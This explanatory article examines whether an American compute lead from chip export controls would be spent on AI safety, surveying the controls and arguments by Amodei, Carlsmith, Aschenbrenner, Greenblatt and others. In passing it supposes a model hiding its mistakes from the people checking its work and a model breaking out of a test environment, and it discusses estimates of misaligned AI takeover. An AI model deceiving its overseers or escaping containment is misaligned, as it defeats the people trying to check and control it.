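# Whether a compute lead over rival states would be spent on AI safety

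## What a compute lead is and what it would mean to spend it on safety

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The government justifies these export controls mainly on military grounds, but some researchers and company leaders defend them because they worry about the dangers of AI itself. They argue that a large lead over Chinese developers would let American and allied developers slow down at a dangerous moment and work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They think developers with a rival close behind would feel unable to slow down.

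It is far from obvious that anyone would use a compute lead to improve safety. A company or government that is ahead may use its advantage to go faster still. Or caution may come from things like accidents, laws or worried customers, and have little to do with who is ahead. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the lead consists of, how the controls affected it, and what would count as giving some of it up.

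### Why chips limit developers, and why more chips are not the same as better models

Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it using a vast amount of text and other data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but in practice it does perhaps 40 percent of that because it is idle much of the time while data reaches it. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The same run would take 3,000 H100s more than two and a half years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

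Developers also need chips for the many small experiments that come before a big run, for serving customers, and for safety research, so a shortage forces them to choose among these uses. Late in 2026, Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, the Hindustan Times reported.

A compute lead is the ratio of one side's compute to the other's. A model lead is the number of months the trailing side needs to match what the leading side's best models can already do. A developer that slows down gives up some of those months, so it would be spending its model lead. The compute lead matters only so far as it produces a model lead.

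The conversion from one to the other is loose, because a trailing developer gains a good deal from the leader's work. It can copy published methods, buy data that has become cheaper, or steal secrets. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. "Fast-following" covers all of these. A toy calculation gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that capability depends only on the compute behind a model, that both sides multiply that compute by *g* every year, and that the leader has *R* times as much. Suppose also that fast-following makes each of the follower's chips worth *f* chips. Then:

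months behind = 12 × log(*R* ÷ *f*) ÷ log(*g*)

With a fourfold compute lead and fourfold yearly growth, the follower is twelve months behind if it learns nothing from the leader (*f* = 1), six months behind if *f* = 2, and level if *f* = 4. If the compute behind the best models grew sixteenfold a year, a fourfold lead would put the follower only six months behind, even with no fast-following. Real capability also depends on talent, data and luck, so the formula can show which way a factor moves the lead but shouldn't be used to forecast its length. It helps explain how Chinese developers could have far fewer chips and still trail by only around six months, the Hindustan Times's figure for the period before the latest restrictions. According to the same article, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has trained powerful models with a fraction of its American rivals' compute.

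Even the ratio is hard to measure, because developers can use chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by the Hindustan Times, estimates that remote access makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Counting only the chips Nvidia lawfully shipped to China would miss both.

### What the chip rules covered, 2022 to 2026

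The controls have changed every year since 2022, and not always in the same direction.

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require licenses for sales to China of advanced chips and computers containing them. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), also listed supercomputer projects, certain foreign-made chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS would by default refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories producing logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips past similar thresholds. The controls therefore limited both what Chinese firms could buy and what they could learn to make.

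The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia kept selling to China by designing two chips with slower links, the A800 and H800. BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023, by dropping the link-speed criterion and adding a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Officials said the new threshold would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS also extended the license requirement to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so that Chinese firms could not avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

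The remaining option was to rent computing power, and many Chinese developers turned to data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 rule, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. In its October 2023 package, BIS had already asked for public comment on the risks from companies that rent out computing. A December 2024 rule targeted a different input, the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

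The Biden administration's last and broadest attempt was the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. A US-led group would have had almost free access, China and other embargoed countries would have had none, and dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced models, the learned numbers that make up a trained system (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days earlier (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025), and the Bureau of Industry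 and Security never enforced it. The older controls on China stayed in place.

The US government then reversed its policy on particular chips twice. Nvidia had built the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It does about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic but has faster memory, which makes it much better at running models than at training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China now needed a license, which in practice stopped them. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

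The H200 is a much stronger chip, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and BIS put this into effect on January 15, 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. The limit is 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 comes to about 15,800. Exporters must show that their sales will not delay American orders, and shipments of a given product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The rule would therefore preserve at least a two-to-one American advantage in any one approved chip, before counting the newer chips that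 China may not buy at all. The change did less than either side of the debate expected, because China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies toward domestic chips. The Hindustan Times does, however, mention a large stockpile said to be in Hong Kong.

On November 16, 2026, BIS finally addressed the renting of computing power, in a rule described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already serve such clients have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,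 Thailand and Brazil now need licenses as well, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. The rule also formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the figures used earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The threshold applies to one data center or to several that share workloads, so it affects large training runs most, because they need thousands of chips working together. Serving customers is easier to split among small unconnected sites.

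A company that slowed down in the summer of 2023 did so while Chinese rivals could still buy H800s, and one that slowed down in the summer of 2026 did so while those rivals could rent Nvidia's most advanced chips in Malaysia. Neither case shows what developers do when tight controls limit their rivals' access to chips, and the November 2026 rule is too recent to have produced a case that does.

### Three ways to spend a lead

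Spending a lead means giving up some of it to lower risk. A developer can do this by training more slowly. For example, a company might be able to start its next large run in March, but its researchers have found that the current model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work, and they do not know why. If the company delays the run until June while they find out, and nothing else was holding it up, the company gives up three months.

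A second way to spend a lead on safety is to release models later. For example, a company might finish a model in January and keep it from the public until May while outside testers try to get it to help with cyberattacks. The company would lose four months of sales, but its capabilities may advance as fast as before if its own engineers use the model during that time to build the next one. The delay may even lengthen the lead, because rivals cannot train their own models on its outputs until they can query it.

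The third is to move compute and staff to safety work. Suppose a company gives its alignment researchers a fifth of the chips it uses for training. In the toy formula, with compute growing fourfold a year, this sets the company back about two months, which is a sixth of a one-year lead but two thirds of a three-month lead. However, some of what a company counts as safety spending would be worth doing even in a flat-out race. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and turned out to make much better products.

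### When an episode counts as spending

Companies and governments describe many kinds of decisions as caution, so a decision supports the claim that a lead over China improves safety only if it passes all three parts of a test.

*Did the step slow capability development?* Answering this requires knowing what the developer would otherwise have done, which outsiders rarely see. Useful evidence includes a published schedule that slipped, a training run that stopped partway, or chips that demonstrably went to other work. A "pause" that coincided with a wait for new hardware did not delay capability development, and neither did a postponed launch if training of the successor continued.

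Whether a company has a lead to spend depends on which rivals it is compared with. An American company can be well ahead of every Chinese developer and a few weeks behind another American one. If it slows down, it spends some of its lead over China and falls further behind its American rival. A company that trails everybody has no lead to spend, whatever its motives.

A step counts as spending the lead only if the lead over China made it possible. Accidents, security problems and chip shortages also slow developers down. Tencent's delay slowed the company's progress on capabilities, but it clearly doesn't count, because Tencent was not ahead and a chip shortage caused the delay.

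The harder cases have two causes. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, one of its models breaks out of a test environment, and the company stops training for two months. The accident explains why the company stopped when it did, but not whether it would have stopped with a Chinese rival two weeks behind, and the argument for export controls depends on that. There would be evidence that the lead mattered if the company cited its margin when it made the decision, and not only in a later speech. The same is true if a competitor with a smaller margin had a similar accident and carried on, or if the company resumed training early because a rival caught up. If developers respond to such accidents in the same way however close the competition is, the lead probably has little effect on whether they stop.

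The test can also be too strict, because a developer that has spent none of its lead may be saving it for a later, more dangerous stage. Its record would look the same as that of a developer that never meant to spend its lead. Observers can tell the two apart in advance by checking whether the developer has committed to slowing down under certain conditions, and whether it does so when those conditions arise.

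## The case that a lead gives room for caution

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for a safety margin in an interview with Schneider (2025) for ChinaTalk. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model not far behind the best American ones. Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to favor export controls after warning for years about the dangers of racing.

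Amodei said the two positions were compatible. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he argued, almost nothing will stop either of them from pushing on, because the technology has so much economic and military value. A common objection to American AI safety laws is that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct." He proposed making America's lead wide enough that it could slow down and still be in front. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the country could perhaps spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be eighteen months ahead.

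He called this his guess at the best approach, said that it "may be futile," and added that having both a lead and caution is hard. The numbers were only an illustration, and he didn't estimate how long the safety work would take.

### What has to be true

Other people have made versions of the same argument, and all of them need roughly five premises:

1. Developers whose rivals are level with them cannot afford to slow down.
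2. Export controls widen the gap without making the leader go faster.
3. A leader with a wider gap can give up part of it and stay ahead.
4. The leader will choose to give up part of it.
5. The time gained lowers the risk.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern whether anyone could slow down safely and whether doing so would help. Only premise 4 concerns whether anyone would choose to slow down, and it does not follow from the others. A company that is rushing mainly because a rival is close might slow down once it has a lead, but a company under other pressures as well might not.

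### Whether level rivals could slow down anyway

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that a race rules out restraint. They often compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives a counterexample in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

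When its rival is rushing, a country does better to rush too, because that lowers the risk of extinction and gives it a world more to its liking if humanity survives. When the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. So there are two stable outcomes: both countries rush, or both go slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Carlsmith made up the figures to show the structure, and he warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless. But if he is right about the structure, two evenly matched rivals could both slow down if each trusted the other to do the same.

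Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks trust is unattainable. His 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argued for a safety margin before Amodei did so publicly, and it calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." In his account, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Near superintelligence, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei was less absolute, telling ChinaTalk that talks with China were worth trying and might make things 10 percent safer, and that a truly convincing demonstration of danger could change both governments' minds. Premise 1 therefore depends on present conditions and would fail if Washington and Beijing both came to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

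### Widening the gap without speeding up

Amodei said in the interview that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its rival. Accelerating uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous capability in January 2030 and Chinese developers six months later. To get a two-year lead by speed alone, the Americans would have to reach it in July 2028. If export controls instead delayed the Chinese developers until January 2032, the Americans would have the same two-year lead and eighteen more months to prepare. Amodei still expected that the United States would have to accelerate somewhat.

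Amodei thought the controls could work against very large chip purchases. He said they were never likely to stop a company from getting 50,000 chips, which is about how many DeepSeek had, by outside estimates he found credible. But a million chips would cost close to $100 billion, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide. He also thought the controls would only need to last for a limited time, because he expected the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and thought Chinese chipmakers would need 10 to 15 years to catch up.

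Aschenbrenner wanted the same margin but was much less confident that chips would provide it. He praised the export controls but thought China could already make good enough chips and might build power plants faster than America, which would let it build the largest data centers. He expected the American lead to come mainly from better algorithms, which he thought could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. Spies could steal those algorithms, or a finished model, so he considered security at the AI companies the most urgent problem.

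Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also worries about theft, because he thinks the most capable states could easily steal the companies' models at present. A stolen model would immediately erase a lead measured in months, although the side with more chips could still run more copies. So controls alone are not enough for premise 2 to hold, because the leader also has to prevent theft.

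### How much time a leader could give up, and what it would buy

Aschenbrenner describes two ways the United States could use part of a lead for safety during what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes much faster. It could delay for six months to get more assurance that its systems are safe, or move a large share of its compute from improving capabilities to alignment research. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put the United States four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks that with so short a lead, it would almost certainly race ahead with no margin for safety.

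Greenblatt suggests that the leader use only as much compute on capabilities as its rival does and put the rest into safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under Greenblatt's rule, ten elevenths of the American total would be free for safety work. Few researchers could use that much compute well today, but AI systems that did alignment research might.

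Greenblatt warns that once AI systems automate AI research, progress may be so fast that even cutting the compute for capabilities to a fifth or a tenth would gain little calendar time. He concludes that a compute lead would probably allow a moderate slowdown, which would be shorter if rivals quickly copied the leader's advances.

Premise 5, that the extra time would lower the risk, rests mostly on expert judgment. Greenblatt puts the overall chance that misaligned AI systems take over at around 40 percent. He would put it at perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic led by three months and used the time to build more carefully. With a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, he thinks the risk would be "substantially lower," though he gives no figure and doubts that this will happen. These are one researcher's estimates, and the three-month lead is a company's lead over its nearest competitor,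 which may well be American. Still, they suggest that a short lead would leave a great deal of risk even if the developer wanted to be careful.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it makes AI only a little safer. Carlsmith compares the benefits of a delay with what people would lose by waiting. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The fall in risk that Greenblatt imagines would be well above that threshold. However, Carlsmith's calculation assumes that everyone slows down together, so it leaves out whatever the United States would lose by letting China catch up.

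Carlsmith calls giving up part of a lead in this way "burning" it. This option is very attractive because one cautious developer can take it without anyone else's agreement. But the developer can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and Carlsmith points out that this may be a very short time if everyone is racing, even if they are all racing to build a lead they can burn later.

### From a safety margin to a chance to set the rules

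Amodei's argument for export controls was at first mainly about power rather than slowing down. He made it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published about a week before the interview. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his claim that, because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

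If an advantage compounds, that is a good reason to want a lead, but it also makes the lead harder to use for safety, because giving up a month early on could lose more ground than giving one up later. In the interview, Amodei acknowledged a tension between staying ahead and being careful, and he offered the six months for safety as a way to ease it.

Amodei made the idea more explicit and more modest in "The Adolescence of Technology." One remedy it proposes is to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. This would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

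Amodei did not say how many months long the buffer might be. He called the result a "slight moderation" in AI development and said that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable. He also thought the buffer could not last more than a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips.

Four months later, Anthropic argued in its 2028 paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly. The company kept the premise about close races, writing that if Chinese developers are level or just behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But it described the purpose of the lead as giving democracies "breathing room" to "set the rules and norms" for the best AI systems. It also expected stronger cyberdefenses,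 economic growth, more leverage over Beijing and better prospects for talks with Chinese experts on safety.

Anthropic never says in the paper that American companies would use the lead to train more slowly, release models later or move compute to safety. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, and the scenario includes no slowdown by American companies. Anthropic asks the government to close the loopholes in the controls, stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would require American developers to use the extra time for caution.

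The paper may not promise a slowdown because it is addressed to policymakers who were deciding about export controls, and many of them would not have welcomed such a promise. Rules and norms could also include a requirement to slow down at dangerous moments. But rules would use the lead for safety only if they bound the side that is ahead, and Anthropic doesn't say that these would. The company also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from tighter controls whether it slowed down or not.

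### Whether the leader will choose to slow down

Premise 4 is the weakest of the five because it is a prediction about what someone will choose under pressures nobody has faced before. Most of the other premises can be checked, at least roughly, by counting chips, comparing models or seeing what alignment researchers achieve with more time.

Some people who take burning a lead seriously have made this uncertainty part of their planning. Greenblatt sorts plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will each one needs, and using a secure American lead is his Plan B. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines a similar set of four. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

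| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments | They agree to slow AI development and verify that the other side complies |
| B | The US government | It builds a lead of at least a year and burns it on automated alignment research, sabotaging Chinese projects if necessary |
| C | The leading company or companies, to some extent | They gather compute and speed up, hoping to buy time for alignment later |
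| D | A handful of employees | Private companies race, and these employees work on the risks as best they can |

Marsh considered Plans C and D the most likely. A national lead helps safety in Plan B, and perhaps in Plan C if the leading companies keep to their intentions. In Plan D, the leading company isn't worried about alignment, so it has no plans to use the extra room for caution that a bigger lead over China would give it.

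Marsh is unsure whether export controls do more good than harm, and says opinions at the AI Futures Project vary. A bigger lead could let the United States spend a larger share of its resources on safety without losing its place. But it could also make American leaders less interested in a deal with China, and Marsh thinks moving from Plan B to Plan A would roughly halve the risk of an AI or human takeover. He also worries that China might respond to an American bid for dominance by escalating, possibly to world war.

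In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China, and lists spending some of the lead on safety as an alternative, now labeled C, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

Amodei argues that a lead would give a safety law a better chance of passing, because opponents could no longer say that China will jump ahead. He also argues that one law could bind all the Western companies, and he told ChinaTalk that even the threat of legislation makes companies behave better. With a law, the government would decide whether to slow down, and it may be more willing to do so than the companies because it doesn't have to worry about losing customers to a competitor.

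However, Amodei's own later account counts against this reply. In "The Adolescence of Technology," he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation, and he put much of the blame on the trillions of dollars at stake, which a wider lead over China would not reduce.

The will to slow down might also come later, with better evidence of danger. In early 2025 Amodei thought the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He expected to learn a lot over the next year and a half, and he told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to produce the evidence. Carlsmith regards political will as the first and most central bottleneck, but he expects that it could change dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized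 60 to 80 million people once they took the threat seriously. If he is right about political will, it makes sense to build a lead before anyone is ready to use it for caution, because building one takes years and a government can change its mind within weeks of a serious accident.

Finally, a lead can be worth having because it gives a country the option to slow down. Aschenbrenner says only that the United States should be able to give up part of its lead "if necessary." Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks, alongside measures on transparency, verification and the government's own expertise. On this view, premise 4 doesn't have to be probable, because the leader might still slow down and couldn't do so without a margin.

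The value of the option to slow down depends on what happens when the leader doesn't use it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without a lead. With a lead, the leader has a one-in-ten chance of slowing down, which would cut the risk to 10 percent. If the lead changes nothing in the other nine cases, it lowers the overall risk by one percentage point. But if it raises the risk in those nine cases to a little over 21 percent, by making the leader bolder or spoiling a deal with China, the lead no longer lowers the overall risk.

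## The case that a lead is spent on going faster

A government that wants to win an AI race has as much reason to support export controls on chips as one that wants time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that racing leads a country to avoid anything that would slow its own frontier AI development and to try to slow its competitors'. Export controls are a way to slow competitors, and a government's support for them doesn't show how it would use the lead.

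There are three separate reasons to expect a state with a compute lead to use it to develop AI faster. The rewards for staying ahead may grow with the lead, nobody may ever consider the lead large enough, and the warnings about China that win support for export controls may also defeat any rule that would slow American developers.

### A larger lead may be worth more to a leader that keeps going

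People who want to win an AI race usually believe that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with invented payoffs. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is in nobody's interest, but they present the case for it this way because they want to argue against its strongest version.

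Now suppose export controls stop China from competing. On these payoffs, the United States gets 3 if it also holds back and 4 if it carries on alone. It carries on, although nobody is close behind and it no longer fears losing, because it still gains more by winning than by holding back.

A lead might even increase that attraction. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI made armies stronger only gradually, other countries could keep up, so an advantage would be decisive only if one country pulled far ahead very quickly. Suppose a decisive advantage requires a twelve-month lead. A country level with its rival has little hope of gaining one, but a country nine months ahead needs only three more months, or nine if it gives up six for safety.

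The motive for going faster may also be commercial. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, and had made a profit for two quarters in a row while beating OpenAI.

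Karpf also doubts that companies can restrain themselves. Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. He predicts that evaluators who are paid a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and that companies will revise any such promise when it gets in their way. This is a good argument for legal enforcement, but weaker evidence that companies use a lead to go faster. Anthropic's planned share sale shows that it wants capital, which it could use for safety research as well as for training. The sale doesn't show that the company moved faster because it was ahead.

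Whether the prize makes a leader hurry depends on what the leader wants. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival will take the smaller risk and build. But if export controls cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent, waiting would be safer. So for a government that only wants to be safe from its rival, a lead creates room for caution, as Amodei hopes. A leader that presses on anyway must want something more, such as dominance, profit, or an earlier start on the cures and economic growth that AI might bring.

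The evidence about what the US government wants is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety assumes that the United States would make safety an important goal. They say that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Yet they point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, including those on the H200, and they doubt that it has consistently raced at all. A government that thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would have little reason to sell its rival better chips.

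Other critics think winning the AI race is worth much less than those competing in it suppose. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line, because other countries soon copy whatever the leader builds. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that a lead could last longer if AI systems began to improve themselves, but they expect even that process to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, where Chinese companies may have advantages.

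If they are right, a well-informed leader has less reason to hurry. But the argument for a safety margin still fails, because a leader whose rivals can catch up in four months cannot delay for six months without losing the lead.

The claim that a bigger lead makes developers go faster would be wrong if they slowed down as their lead grew. For example, an American company well ahead of everybody might cut its training compute even while customers were asking for a better model, and speed up again only when a rival got close.

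### Why no lead may count as large enough

A country can argue against slowing down because its lead is small and it has no time to lose, or because its lead is large and it shouldn't throw the advantage away. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief that would make both arguments permanent. Under this belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Somebody who believes this will not slow down whether the lead is two months or two years, because the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

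People have used the China argument against regulation both when the measured gap was fairly wide and when it was narrow. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI," which implied that America still had the lead. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said that the race had turned out to be very competitive, and that this was why Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The two episodes show that the argument can persist through a large change in the gap, but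 they involved different people and different rules, so they don't show that anyone would have opposed regulation whatever the gap.

Nobody has settled how to measure the lead, so anyone who wants a reason to hurry can find a measure on which the country is behind. Bauschard (2026) observes in *The Race to What?* that one country can have the best models while another has more robots, factories or working AI systems in its hospitals. The definition of winning can also change. Transformer describes how many in the Biden administration thought of winning as reaching AGI first, while Sacks defined it as getting the world to run on American technology. An American company could build AGI first without meeting Sacks's definition.

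A large lead may also create a new reason to hurry, because it could provoke China to act, and a leading country that expected an attack would want to reach AGI before it came. Bauschard writes that a lead Washington regards as a cushion could look to China like "a closing window." He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

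Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead wide enough to use for safety would also be wide enough to provoke an attack from China. In their view, China might not attack if it thought it could still win, but it would think so only if the race was very close. Both countries would then have to put almost everything into speed, which would eliminate the safety buffer.

The dilemma depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, and they may not. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the leader's AI were visibly improving itself. China might therefore tolerate a large American lead for years and become dangerous only near the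 end, which is when Aschenbrenner and others want to use the lead.

In his September essay, as Bauschard reports it, Amodei proposes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The belief that Abiri describes would not let them slow down at all. But Amodei's rule sets only a maximum, so a leader that never slowed down would also be following it. An advance commitment that named the number of months would better answer the suspicion that no lead is ever enough.

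### How companies use the China argument

Advocates of export controls have to persuade politicians that losing to China would be a disaster. Once persuaded, a politician may oppose anything else that could help China win, including safety rules for American companies.

Companies were using the argument well before the first chip controls. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. He was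 testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. By April 2023, the AI Now Institute was reporting that industry and national security figures were using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

Supporters of export controls had different motives, but some made similar claims. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo says that researchers first proposed controlling compute to prevent dangerous uses of AI in general, and that the focus shifted to China around 2021 and 2022. His example is Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen." By 2025, Triolo writes, Amodei firmly supported winning that race.

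Companies that dislike regulation have since used the argument on a much larger scale. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race in 2025 and warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to back candidates who favor the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Arbel and Tokson report that when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against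 China."

Companies have also used the argument against export controls. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic favors both the controls and modest regulation. So a company can warn about China without opposing safety rules, and companies seem to use these warnings to support whatever policy they already prefer.

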